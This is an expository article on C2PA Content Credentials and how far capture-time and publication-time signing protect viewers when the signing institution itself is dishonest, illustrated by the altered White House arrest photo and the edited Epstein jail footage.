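# Capture-Time and Publication-Time Provenance When the Signing Authority Is Not Trusted

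## What a signature on a picture proves, and what a dishonest signer can do

Digital provenance means attaching a record to a photograph or video of where it came from and how it has been changed since. A camera, editing program or publisher writes the record and signs it cryptographically, and a viewer's software can later check the signature. The best-known format is an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Records in this format are publicly called Content Credentials. Provenance is capture-time if the camera signs the record when the picture is taken, and publication-time if a publisher signs it on release.

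The usual designs protect an honest signer from an outside forger, such as someone who alters a newspaper's photograph and passes it off as the newspaper's work. But the forger may be the signing authority itself, the institution that controls the keys or decides who may hold them. This can be a government office, a publisher, a police force or a camera manufacturer, and any of these may have a motive to alter or misdescribe a picture. A signing authority that does so is a dishonest signer, and its signatures are mathematically as valid as an honest signer's.

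### One photograph, from shutter to web page

In an invented case, a city's water department maintains a flood wall. At 14:05 on a Tuesday, an employee photographs the wall, and the picture shows a long crack. A colleague crops and brightens the file that afternoon, and the department puts it on its website at 16:30.

The first tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, which people usually write as 64 characters. Brightening one pixel produces a hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash, but the best general search for such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make. A hash alone doesn't protect a file, because whoever changes the file can compute a new hash and publish that instead.

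A digital signature ties the hash to a key. The department's software generates two linked numbers, a private key k, which the department keeps secret, and a public key K, which it publishes. To sign a file x, the software computes s = Sign(k, H(x)) from the private key and the file's hash. To check the signature, a viewer's software hashes the file it has received and runs Verify(K, H(x), s), which returns yes only if somebody used k to sign exactly that hash. Nobody can in practice work out k from K.

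If an outsider paints out the crack in the picture after the department has signed it, the viewer's software computes a different hash and the check fails. If the colleague paints it out at 15:00 and the department signs at 16:00, the department signs the hash of the altered picture, and the check succeeds. A valid signature proves that somebody in control of k signed these bytes, together with any statements in the same signed bundle (a manifest, in the C2PA format). It does not prove that the wall is sound or that it exists.

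The May 2025 version of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, allows the signed hash to cover all or only part of a file. Signers can leave the older kind of embedded metadata, where photographers often keep captions and dates, outside the hash.

A public key is only a number, so a forger can generate a key pair and publish the public key under the department's name. To guard against this, a certificate issuer signs a statement, called a certificate, that a given public key belongs to a given party or product. A higher issuer may have certified the issuer's own key, and so on up to an issuer that the viewer's software accepts without further proof. The list of accepted issuers is the trust list. C2PA (2025) notes in a white paper that websites and signed PDF documents rely on the same certificate technology, and names comparable lists from Adobe, the European Union and the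 CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for website certificates.

C2PA introduced its official list of accepted certificate issuers with version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024. An older C2PA text on hardware attestation left the choice of issuers to other organisations. Issuers on the list give certificates to the hardware and software that signs, so the name a viewer finds in a certificate may be that of a camera or a program rather than a person or office the viewer could recognise.

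Every link in this chain concerns identity. An issuer establishes who holds a key and whether the holder meets the issuer's rules, but does not examine the pictures. Under C2PA's guiding principles, the format should not judge whether provenance data are "good" or "bad", only whether they are well formed, free from tampering and associated with the file. C2PA makes the signer's identity the basis of all trust decisions and leaves the viewer to judge the signer. This can be reasonable when the signer is a long-established newspaper, but it gives the viewer very little when the signer is the doubtful party.

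### Four places to sign

The flood-wall picture passes through four places where something could sign it, and the signature means something different at each.

The earliest place to sign is the image sensor, the chip that turns light into numbers. A signature made there covers the raw readings before any software has processed them. Apple introduced a design of this kind, Apple Reference Image, in September 2026. To turn the raw readings into a viewable picture, software must reconstruct colour, adjust brightness and compress the result. The developed picture therefore needs a second signature, and the viewer must trust whoever developed it.

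The next possible signer is the camera's own software, which is the standard's stock example. The camera writes a record containing details about itself, a thumbnail and hashes of the photograph, signs the record, and embeds it in the finished JPEG. The signature covers the JPEG and the camera's statements about it, but not anything that happened between the sensor and the signing software, so a viewer has to assume that the camera is running the software its maker shipped.

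An editing program can also sign a picture. Its signature covers the edited file and can cover a list of edits, such as a crop or a filter, and a reference to the earlier record. Under the standard, each edit is meant to preserve the existing record and add to it, but this depends on the program and the person using it. The program supplies the list of edits, and a viewer without the original picture cannot redo them to check the list.

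The publisher signs last, in this case the water department at 16:30. Its signature covers the file as released and proves that the department released it, whatever happened to the file before then.

A signature exposes only the changes made after signing. Apple (2026) uses this rule to argue for signing in the sensor. It says that systems on the C2PA model attach their records after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can go unnoticed by the viewer. The criticism is fair, but signing earlier also places more trust in the sensor's manufacturer. The water department controls the publisher's key, the editors and the photographers, but not the sensor's key. A dishonest signer would control that key if it were the manufacturer.

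### What a timestamp proves

A dishonest signer can set a clock wrong and has reason to. The remedy is a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. The department sends it the hash of the signed record, so the authority need not see the picture. It returns a signed statement that it received this hash at 16:05. In the older C2PA text this is a countersignature, meaning that the timestamp authority signs the claim after the signer does.

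Nobody can compute the hash of a file that does not exist yet, so the record must have existed by 16:05. C2PA's implementation guidance accurately calls this "proof of existence". The timestamp does not prove when the picture was taken, which could have been five minutes or five years earlier.

A lower bound works the other way round and needs something that nobody could have had earlier. Let the timestamp authority issue a token r at time a. The token contains the authority's own signature, which nobody else can produce, so nobody held r before a. If the signed record includes r, somebody made the record after a. Add an ordinary timestamp at time b, and the moment t of signing is boxed in:

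a ≤ t ≤ b

Apple's system uses this construction. According to the company's description, quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), the phone regularly requests a fresh token, on average every 15 minutes across the world, and keeps the latest one. After the shot it requests a second timestamp, and both go into the signed data. A poor connection widens the interval but doesn't make it false. For example, a phone that loses its connection at 13:10 and regains it at 18:00 can still take a picture at 14:05, with bounds almost five hours apart.

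When the signer is the suspect, the lower bound applies to the signed record, but it applies to the capture itself only if the sensor signs the pixels and token together at that moment. Otherwise, the department can use an existing photograph from last spring, before the crack opened, and put it in a record signed this afternoon with this afternoon's token. The bounds on the record would be correct even though the photograph was a year old.

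A timestamp also does not disprove a false early date. If the department alters a picture in March and dates it January, a March timestamp shows only that the file existed by March, which is consistent with January. A viewer can guard against backdating only by ignoring the signer's date and treating the picture as no older than its earliest independent timestamp. This distinction matters in the C2PA standard, which since May 2025 has allowed a "claimed signature creation time" alongside timestamps from outside authorities. The authority must also be independent of whoever the viewer distrusts. Both of Apple's bounds come from Apple's own timestamp service, which does not help someone who doubts Apple.

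### Who takes part

Eight parties can help produce or check a signed picture, and one institution often acts as several of them. For example, a police force may employ the photographer, the editor and the publisher, and a government may also run a certificate issuer.

| Party | What it does | What others must trust it for |
|---|---|---|
| Camera maker | Builds the sensor and software and installs their keys | Keys that only genuine cameras hold, and software that signs only what the sensor recorded |
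| Photographer | Chooses the scene, the moment and the frame | A real scene in front of the lens |
| Editor | Turns the camera file into the released file | A complete account of the changes |
| Publisher | Releases the file and signs it | An accurate description, and the same file for everyone |
| Certificate issuer | Certifies who holds which key | Certificates only for the parties named in them |
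| Log | Keeps a public record to which entries can be added but from which none can be removed unnoticed | One and the same list for every reader |
| Witness | Confirms having seen a record, a log state or a time | Independence from the signer |
| Viewer | Checks the record and draws a conclusion | Nothing |

The dishonest signer considered from here on has valid keys and certificates, owns genuine cameras, directs its own staff and runs its own website. It cannot find two files with the same hash or sign with a key that belongs to someone independent of it. The second limit holds only while the other key holders remain independent. A state that can give orders to the timestamp authority or the certificate issuer removes that limit one key holder at a time.

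An outside forger can strip a record off a picture, or sign with a key that no listed issuer has certified, but cannot change a signed picture and keep the signature valid. A dishonest signer can do all of the following, and the signature will pass the basic check each time.

1. It can alter the picture and then sign it. The colleague removes the crack before the department signs. This is the simplest abuse, and publication signing by itself offers no defence against it.

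2. It can sign a false description. The pixels are untouched, but the signed text gives another wall, another day, or the word "unedited". The signature covers the text as faithfully as it covers the picture, and truth does not enter into either.

3. It can backdate. After the wall fails in June, the department signs a reassuring picture and dates it April. This works on viewers who accept the signer's own date, and on everyone if the timestamp authority cooperates.

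4. It can drop the earlier record. The camera signed the original file at 14:05. The department exports the altered picture without the camera's record and signs it afresh, as though the file's history began at its own desk. Provenance under the C2PA standard is opt-in, and records also get lost when software discards metadata, so a picture without a camera record is ordinary and a viewer has no particular reason for suspicion.

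5. It can replace or vary the published version later. On Friday the department puts a new file at the same web address, with a new signature. Or it serves one file to an insurer and another to the local newspaper, each validly signed. Neither recipient learns of the other file unless they compare.

6. It can stage or recapture a scene. The department pastes plaster over the crack for an hour, or photographs a screen that shows the altered picture, so that a genuine camera signs a picture of a picture. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the photographed screen against Apple's design within days of its publication. Camera makers can test for recapture, with mixed results, but the signature itself is correct: the sensor did record that light.

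7. It can withhold or select. The employee took forty pictures, thirty-nine of them with the crack in view, and the department publishes the fortieth. Nothing in the file is false. Only evidence that the other thirty-nine exist could embarrass the department, and the department holds it.

A single deception may combine several of these. For instance, a signer who alters a picture can often avoid detection by also dropping the camera's earlier record, which would contain a hash that no longer matches and a thumbnail that still shows the crack.

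### The arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

Two American cases show what such conduct can look like, or be mistaken for, outside the invented water department. Neither depended on a signature, so neither is a failure of signing. They are useful because of how people found out what had happened.

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, over a protest that had disrupted a service at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where a local immigration enforcement official serves as a pastor. That morning the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong's face is calm. About half an hour later the White House account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that she was now sobbing, with tears running down her face. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version, according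 to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. An AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), noted that the post had no disclaimer, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* found no watermark or other sign of editing on the image. The altered version also darkened her skin, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

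The alteration was easy to detect because Noem, a cabinet member, had posted the unaltered picture half an hour earlier, and anyone could compare the two. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* ran both through several image search engines, which found that the calm version first appeared in Noem's posts and the crying version first appeared on the White House account.

A second record came from outside the government. Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest, and she released the video the next day. It runs for more than seven minutes, and she never appears to cry in it (Brook and Raza, 2026, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, Associated Press). One of the agents was also filming. When she objected, he said his recording would not end up on Twitter and told her, "We don't want to create a false narrative."

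Software that looks for traces of AI did less well than the plain comparison. Google's SynthID, which searches images for hidden marks that Google's AI tools insert, first flagged the crying image as the product of those tools. It then classed the image as authentic in a later test that The Intercept ran at Google's request, and Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. According to EFF, The New York Times got a clearer result from another detector, Resemble.AI, which rated Noem's picture real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. The Times also produced near copies of the crying version by asking Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's photograph. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that AI was probably involved but that the exact method was unclear.

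When reporters asked whether the photograph was altered, the White House press office did not deny it and sent them a link to a post by the spokesman Kaelan Dorr that said, "The memes will continue." An attorney for Levy Armstrong complained that the picture would prejudice potential jurors, since the government that published it was also prosecuting her.

If both offices had signed their posts, viewers would have had two validly signed pictures of the same moment with different facial expressions, and anyone who saw only the White House version would have noticed nothing wrong. In terms of the list, the White House would have altered and then signed (1) and dropped any earlier record (4). Timestamps would have helped somewhat by showing that the calm version existed half an hour before anyone could show that the crying one did. But people can stamp files in any order, so an office that published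 the altered picture first and never published the original would also have had the earliest stamp.

EFF argues that without the mistake of posting second, the public might never have known what really happened during the arrest. That seems a little too strong, given the husband's video, but the video does support EFF's conclusion that contradicting a government requires recordings the government does not own.

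### The jail footage

The other case is less clear. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FBI released nearly 11 hours of surveillance video from the Metropolitan Correctional Center, the federal jail in Manhattan where the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in August 2019 while awaiting trial on sex trafficking charges. In the accompanying memorandum, the DOJ and FBI (2025) said that the FBI had enhanced the footage by adjusting its contrast, colour and sharpness, and they linked to the "full raw and enhanced videos". Since they had disclosed the processing of the enhanced file, the dispute was over the file labelled "raw".

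According to FOX 7 Austin's *Jeffrey Epstein prison video had nearly 3 minutes cut from it*, forensic specialists who read that file's metadata at the request of the magazine WIRED found traces of the editing program Adobe Premiere Pro. They concluded that an editor had assembled the video from at least two clips, one of which was 2 minutes and 53 seconds longer than what the department released. PetaPixel's *Metadata Reveals Epstein Security Video Was Edited, Wired Finds* adds that someone had saved the file at least four times in 23 minutes on 23 May 2025, and that the metadata listed the two clips under "Ingredients", with file names containing times from the previous day. Separately, the clock in the picture jumps from 11:58:58 p.m. to midnight.

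A CBS News review reached much the same conclusion from what is visible on screen. A cursor and a menu appear in the picture, and the frame changes shape slightly at midnight. Its experts thought the video was probably a screen recording made of two joined segments, not a direct export from the jail's recorder. Government sources told CBS that the FBI held the raw video and that the department had released something else.

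This is evidence that the file was processed, not that anyone meant to deceive, and the specialists did not claim otherwise. Farid, whom WIRED also consulted, said he would turn the file away if a lawyer brought it to him for use in court, but he allowed that the footage may simply have needed conversion to a usable format. The content of the 2 minutes and 53 seconds is unknown. It could be surveillance footage or an idle screen at the end of a recording.

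The FBI referred WIRED to the Justice Department, which did not answer. On 8 July Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the jail's old system reset itself every night and lost the same minute each time, and the Bureau of Prisons confirmed her statement to CBS News. On 2 September the House Oversight Committee published records that it had subpoenaed from the Justice Department (*Oversight Committee Releases Epstein Records Provided by the Department of Justice*, 2025), including video that contains the missing minute. According to CBS News' *What the "missing minute" in the Jeffrey Epstein jail video shows*, a man, probably a member of staff at the end of his shift, walks off towards the exit during that minute. So the attorney general's explanation was wrong, and the missing minute showed nothing suspicious.

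The September version has no metadata. It is 352 by 240 pixels at 4 frames per second, while the July release is 1920 by 1080 at about 30, and its on-screen text has a different format. Experts told CBS News that the export method could account for the poorer quality. Still, the public now has two official versions of the same night, and nobody outside the government can tie either to the machine that recorded it.

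A Justice Department signature on the July file would have verified. It would have covered the file as it left the editing program, along with the words "full raw". Signing those words is capability 2 if the signer knew they were false and an honest mistake if not. The metadata that exposed the assembly was left by an editing program and was unsigned. Anybody could have deleted it before release, and a careful dishonest signer would have.

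Even a perfect export would not have settled part of the dispute, which was about the camera's field of view, because a signature over pixels does not verify what the camera could see. The memorandum said the camera would have captured anyone who entered Epstein's tier from the common area. CBS News reconstructed the unit from official diagrams and found that the staircase to the tier was almost entirely out of frame. Five video experts agreed that a person could have reached the tier unseen. CBS said its review does not refute the finding of suicide.

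The rest could only have been remedied six years earlier, when the FBI seized the jail's recorder five days after the death. If someone had hashed its contents that day and had an outside authority timestamp the hash, anyone could later have checked whether a copy of those files was identical to the original, and a screen recording would have failed immediately. The hash would not have shown whether the files had been altered in the five days before the seizure.

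## Signing at publication

The water department signs its flood-wall picture at 16:30, when it puts the file on its website. Whether that signature protects anyone from the department depends on what it covers.

### How the software builds a manifest

The C2PA standard uses the term "claim generator" for the software that writes a record. It can be a photo editor, a camera's built-in software or, as here, the system that runs the department's website. Let x be the finished file, which the colleague has cropped and brightened.

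The generator first writes assertions, each a separate statement about the file. For example, a₁ might read "cropped; brightness raised", a₂ might give the department as publisher, and a₃ might hold a thumbnail. Some assertions come from the generator's own work, such as a crop it made, while others come from outside, such as a caption typed by an employee. In its security guidance, C2PA advises programs that display records to distinguish the two, so that viewers don't mistake a typed caption for something the software observed.

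Next the generator computes the file's hash, d = H(x), and stores d as assertion a₄. The hash skips the bytes reserved for the manifest, which will be embedded in the file. C2PA calls this a hard binding because it matches only this exact file. A signer can also add a soft binding, such as an invisible watermark, which may match several files but helps software find the manifest again after a website has stripped it from the file.

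The generator then gathers everything into a claim:

c = [name of the generator, H(a₁), H(a₂), H(a₃), H(a₄)]

and signs it:

s = Sign(k, H(c))

It attaches the certificate for K and can add a timestamp from an outside authority. The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest.

Suppose an outsider now paints out the crack. The new file x′ does not match d. If the outsider replaces d with H(x′), a₄ no longer matches the claim. If the outsider updates the claim too, the signature fails, and only the holder of k can make a new one.

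### The department alters the picture

The first capability listed for a dishonest signer is altering the picture before signing it, as when the department itself paints out the crack. Its software receives only the altered picture, x′, and processes it exactly as it would an unaltered one. The table compares this case with an outsider who changes the picture after signing and leaves the manifest unchanged.

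| Check | Outsider alters after signing | Department alters before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Did the holder of k sign this claim? | Passes | Passes |
| Do the assertions match the hashes in the claim? | Passes | Passes |
| Does the file match d? | Fails, because d = H(x) | Passes, because d = H(x′) |
| Does the certificate lead to a listed issuer? | Passes | Passes |

The department's version passes validation even though a₁, "cropped; brightness raised", is now a false account of the edits. The validator, the software that checks the manifest, only compares the hash of a₁ with the hash in the claim. A match proves that nobody has changed the wording since the department signed it. To detect the false account, the validator would have to compare x′ with x or with the wall itself, and it has neither. C2PA notes that its specification sets no requirements for validating an assertion's content.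 A signing service may check the values it signs, but C2PA describes this as a way to limit abuse of the service, not as a reason for the public to believe the statements.

The department doesn't need to write anything false. If the colleague paints out the crack in a program that keeps no records, the publishing software can truthfully record that it opened a file and exported it. C2PA writes in its introductory explainer that when a crop leaves a similar gap in the record, whoever signs next "implicitly attests to the crop action". On that reading, the department is also responsible for painting out the crack, although the record doesn't mention it. A viewer would have to know about the edit to hold the department responsible.

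C2PA's explainer warns that a record of a picture's history does not by itself show whether the picture is "true, accurate or factual". It is less careful about well-known publishers, whose records are supposed to let a reader understand that a picture "definitely came from them, and wasn't manipulated". The records do show that the picture came from the publisher, but they rule out manipulation only after signing, and the sentence omits that limit.

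The security guidance also assumes that attackers "do not have access to private keys", though they may try to steal them. This assumption fails for a dishonest signer, who already has the key. The closest case that C2PA analyses is an issuer that gives a signing key to a malicious party. It concludes that the resulting manifests "will pass validation checks", which continues until someone revokes the certificate and the revocation reaches viewers' software. The one firm limit is that a key holder cannot sign as anyone else. The department can lie about the wall in its own name, but it can't produce a reassuring report that carries the county engineer's signature.

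### From the actor to the product

That limit is useful only if viewers can tell who the signer is, and C2PA has changed whose identity the signature should establish. In version 1.4 of its security guidance, C2PA based trust on "the identity of the actor associated with the cryptographic signing key", where an actor could be a person, an organisation, a device or a pseudonym. In version 2.0 the phrase became "the identity of the claim generator", and C2PA explained that "actor" no longer referred to humans or organisations. The main C2PA specification uses the more neutral word "signer".

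Under the older model, the water department could get a certificate in its own name, and a viewer had to decide whether to believe it. Under the newer model, the certificate may belong to a publishing program. The viewer then learns that a genuine copy of the program wrote the record, but has to find out separately who was using it.

Certifying the program gives a viewer some reason to think that a conforming editor records its own edits correctly, because C2PA sets requirements for tools that create records, separate from those for tools that read them. But the department chooses which file to open in the editor. If someone removed the crack earlier in another program, the editor will accurately record its own edits to a picture that is already false.

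In April 2026 the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, announced that its WordPress signing tool had achieved C2PA conformance. A publisher can run a tool like this on its own website, where its staff decide what goes into it.

The newer model may give the software company some power over the department. If the company keeps the signing key k on its own servers, the department never holds it, and the company can stop signing for the department. C2PA advises such services to sign only the types of statement they expect from a given client. This prevents some misuse, such as adding an identity statement that the company never checked, but the company still sees only the files that the department sends it.

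An extension can bring the institution's name back. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes a statement in which a named party uses its own credential to sign a list of hashes that point to other assertions in the manifest. The document treats this as a trust signal independent of the claim generator's signature. The two signatures are technically independent because they come from different keys, but when the water department's staff trigger both with one click, the second gives the viewer a name to hold responsible and no further check on the picture.

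### News publishers' certificates

News organisations had reason to want their own names on their records, because a certificate that identifies editing software does little for a broadcaster whose logo turns up on fake clips. IPTC launched its Verified News Publishers List in September 2024 with the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR, and described signing by the publisher itself as a key requirement for many outlets (IPTC, 2024).

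IPTC names only eight publishers on the list so far: the original three, Deutsche Welle, the news agencies AFP and NTB, France Télévisions and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. More are obtaining certificates. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) describes working out how the list would scale to many publishers as one of the responsible committee's main tasks.

Under a policy that IPTC updated on 2 November 2026, a publisher needs a credential from IPTC and a certificate from a commercial issuer to get on the list. IPTC checks the publisher before giving it the credential. The certificate issuer, which must normally be one of five approved companies, confirms that the organisation is real and registered and that the applicant acts on its behalf. The names on the credential and the certificate have to match. IPTC then adds the certificate to the list, which validators can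 consult alongside C2PA's own list.

The policy also bars certificates that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing one would make all of the vendor's customers verified publishers. With this rule, IPTC has deliberately returned to using signatures to identify organisations.

Some publishers have moved beyond testing. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts with its listed certificate, according to IPTC's *Media Provenance*. IPTC also reports that, at a summit in Tokyo in October 2026, a Japanese broadcaster revealed it had been using C2PA in production for a year, and Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism. AFP is further behind on video. It is working with the media software company Dalet on a trial system due in the first quarter of 2027, according to 久遠 (2026), *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*.

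This process does not test the pictures. IPTC states that it "makes no claims about the truth of the publisher's content", and it does not judge editorial position. It removes a listed certificate only in exceptional circumstances. The policy's examples are a certificate that IPTC added in error and one whose issuer refuses to revoke it after IPTC has withdrawn the publisher's credential. Publishing a doctored photograph is not among the examples, so a listed state broadcaster that did so might well stay on the list.

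This restraint is probably right for a trade body. If IPTC removed publishers from its list over disputed pictures, it would have to judge their journalism, and governments with grievances would complain to it. But the restraint also means that the list protects publishers from impersonation while doing very little to protect readers from listed publishers that mislead them.

### The UK government's trial

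On 6 October 2026 Government Communications, part of the British Cabinet Office, said that the government was trying out Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. The announcement, *Content Credentials: how we're helping you spot trusted government content*, said the credentials would help readers check that what they see is "genuinely from government and has not been misleadingly altered". It said readers could use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to "instantly check" who created the content, whether someone had edited it or used AI to generate it, and whether it came from an official government channel.

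A signature can support the promise about origin if the certificate identifies the government and not just a program the government uses. This helps people who receive fake official notices. The promise about alteration holds against outsiders but not against the government itself, because a viewer who inspects a file learns of an edit or AI generation only if the record contains it, and the government's own staff and software write the record.

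There is no sign that the British trial involves any dishonesty, but its announcement mentions origin and honesty in the same sentence, so a reader could reasonably take a valid credential as evidence of both. If the White House had signed its altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a similar check would have correctly confirmed that the picture came from an official government channel.

### A chain of trust, or an accountable signer

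Neal Krawetz, in *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, objects to the whole arrangement. Krawetz, who works on image forensics at Hacker Factor, starts from ordinary metadata, which is only as good as the honesty of the person who entered it. In his account C2PA keeps that weakness and adds more parties for the viewer to trust. The viewer has to assume that:

- the statements in the manifest fit the picture;
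- the issuer gave the certificate to an authorised party;
- the signers checked what they signed, which the standard does not require;
- later signers left earlier claims alone;
- the checking software works properly;
- the signature covers the whole file, which the standard does not require either;
- the thousands of people said to have reviewed the design really did so.

He expects that ordinary users "will blindly trust C2PA", and that a forensic analyst who can prove an alteration will then have to argue against the credential as well as the forger. He demonstrated a forged record live during his talk. He acknowledged in his summary that the forgery's signature was untrusted, so a viewer who noticed and understood that warning would have had some protection. He prefers to check a file for inconsistencies, as forensic examiners do, regardless of who vouches for it.

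C2PA intends the signature to identify the signer. It lists non-repudiation among its security principles, meaning that signers cannot later deny having signed. The viewer then decides whether to trust the signer. On this view, a chain of named parties is better than an anonymous file because each party has a reputation to lose.

A dishonest signer affects the two arguments differently. Most of the assumptions on Krawetz's list do not matter here. In the flood-wall case, the issuer certified the right department, the validator works, the signature covers the whole file and nobody has tampered with earlier claims. The deception succeeds because the first assumption on the list is false. Strengthening the others would not help, and the improvements C2PA can most easily make, such as stricter issuers and better validators, only strengthen the others. Krawetz is therefore right that the scheme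 rests on honesty, but the length of the chain does not matter for this problem.

The accountability argument depends on somebody having independent evidence that the picture is false. Without that evidence, the department's reputation does not suffer, and the signature may even improve it. The argument also depends on the signer caring about being caught. In the Levy Armstrong case, the White House disputed neither the posting nor the alteration, so a signature would have added very little.

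Signing at publication would do more where the institution wants to back away from a picture. Suppose the department quietly swaps the file on its website after the wall fails, and an insurer has kept the earlier signed file. A screenshot would prove little, since anyone can fake one, but the signed file proves that somebody in control of the department's key released that exact picture. The department can't plausibly call it a forgery. It can still claim that a thief had the key, which is embarrassing to admit but hard to disprove. Signing therefore offers a real benefit against a dishonest signer, but only to people who kept a copy, and only after the harm has happened.

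### A valid record on a picture that contradicts it

Krawetz wants checks for inconsistency, and an experiment by Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) shows why they are needed and how much they can do. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* examines pictures that carry both a C2PA manifest and an invisible watermark in the pixels that marks the picture as AI-generated. Separate software checks the manifest and the watermark, and neither check uses the other's result.

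The researchers generated 500 images with AI and embedded a 256-bit watermark in each one using a system called Pixel Seal. They then signed two versions of each image. One version's manifest disclosed that AI had made the image, while the other's described only an edit in a photo program and left out the AI origin. The paper says the C2PA specification permits this omission. The same key signed both versions, and the same outside authority timestamped them.

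All 500 misleading manifests were cryptographically valid. The detector still recovered an average of 99.9 per cent of the watermark's 256 bits, where guessing would recover about half. The team also put an image through the public Content Credentials Verify site, which labelled it AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest. When the same pixels carried the misleading manifest, the site labelled them human-edited and did not mention AI. The cryptography was intact, but the system had wrongly assumed that the signer would tell the truth about where the picture came from.

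In both cases, the site warned only that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a certificate from a listed issuer would remove the warning but not the contradiction. They did not test this, but their argument is convincing because the issuer check doesn't involve the pixels, and a dishonest signer in the sense used here already has such a certificate.

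Their remedy is to check both the manifest and the watermark and compare the results. If a valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the detector finds an AI watermark, the software flags a contradiction. In a test on 3,500 images, this rule sorted all of them correctly, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded to imitate a screenshot before signing. The perfect score should be read with some caution because the researchers chose a robust watermark, inserted it themselves and knew which pattern to look for. The test also included no signed photographs from a real camera, so it gives only indirect evidence about how often the rule would wrongly flag honest publishers' work.

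The rule would be valuable against a careless signer, and it takes little effort to apply. An official who asks a commercial AI tool to add tears to a face may not know that the tool has marked the result. Detection is less reliable in practice than in the experiment, though, as SynthID's two contradictory results on the White House image show. A careful signer would use a generator that adds no watermark, or would remove the mark. Genuine photographs have no AI watermark either, so a missing one would look normal, although Nemecek and colleagues suggest that removal leaves an observable absence. They concede that when a watermark fails, the misleading manifest is the only signal left and even their combined check finds nothing. If the water department's colleague paints out the crack with an ordinary retouching brush, the edit adds no watermark.

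## How a viewer's software checks a signed picture

If the colleague's retouching leaves no watermark, a viewer of the flood-wall picture has only the manifest as evidence and needs a validator to read it. The validator may be a website that accepts uploads or a program on the viewer's computer. It runs a fixed set of checks, and the signer supplies much of the data it checks.

### From the file to a verdict

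C2PA (2026) lists the checks in version 2.3 of its specification in no particular order, but it requires a validator to look for a valid timestamp before tracing the signer's certificate to the trust list. The validator first looks for a manifest inside the file. If it finds none, it can look for one stored elsewhere on the web. A picture that several programs have handled may contain several manifests. The last is the active one, which in this case is the department's.

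The validator then hashes the file, skipping any bytes the signer has marked as excluded, and compares the result with d, the hash in the manifest. It also hashes every assertion and compares each result with the hash recorded in the claim. If any hash doesn't match, validation fails.

The validator also checks the claim's signature with the public key K from the manifest's certificate, and verifies that the certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if its contents, signature and dates are in order, and "trusted" only if the certificate chain also ends at a listed issuer. The trust list catches signers who have no certificate from a listed issuer. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, the blogger Sean Goedecke reports that when he checked one of Krawetz's forged images, he got a warning that the signature came from an unknown source.

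A certificate runs for a limited period, from n to e, and the validator has to choose a moment τ to test against it:

τ = b if the manifest has an accepted timestamp b, and τ = now if it has none

The record passes if the time the validator uses falls within the certificate's validity period. The validator uses the time in the timestamp, or the current time if the timestamp is missing, malformed or from an unlisted authority. If the department's certificate expires on 31 December, a picture with an accepted timestamp from the day of signing can still pass years later, but a picture without one fails from 1 January.

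The remaining check is whether the certificate has been revoked. An issuer revokes a certificate if, for example, a thief has copied the key. The signer's software can ask the issuer for a signed statement of the certificate's status and store it in the manifest. If the manifest has no such statement, the validator may ask the issuer over the internet. The specification first says that a validator "shall attempt" to discover the status, but then makes the online query optional because it could show an observer which picture the viewer is checking. Skipping the query produces an informational code, not a failure. If the issuer offers no way to check the status, the validator must treat the certificate as good.

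| Check | What it depends on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Which bytes the hash covers | The signer |
| Signature | The key and the wording of the claim | The signer |
| Certificate | Which issuers count | C2PA for the standard list; the validator's maker and user for additions |
| Timestamp | Whether there is one, and what time it gives | The signer for the first; the timestamp authority for the second |
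| Revocation | The certificate's status, and whether anyone asks | The issuer for the first; the validator's maker for the second |

### Who runs the trust list

C2PA manages the trust list through its conformance program, which approves products and certificate issuers. C2PA soft-launched the program in June 2025 and then opened it to software developers, device makers and issuers, according to *Raising the bar for trust* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes Content Credentials. The program publishes the list of issuers, a list of approved products and a separate list of timestamp authorities. Goedecke counted 26 certificates on the issuer list in about July 2026. One issuer can hold several certificates, so there may be fewer issuers.

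Before the official list, validators used an unofficial interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Pictures signed under the interim list while their certificates were valid still count as valid under the older rules. A validator may consult both lists if it tells the viewer which one applied. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the public Verify site was still using the interim list early in 2026, so viewers with different tools could be relying on different sets of issuers.

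A company that wants its camera or editor on the product list applies to the program. The issuer SSL.com says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it can supply the working certificate only after C2PA has approved the product. C2PA gives each approved product a maximum assurance level based on the security of its design. The issuer writes a level into each certificate, and a particular copy of the product may get a lower one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The program started with two levels, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), while slides from a November 2025 summit hosted by LF Decentralized Trust (2025) list four.

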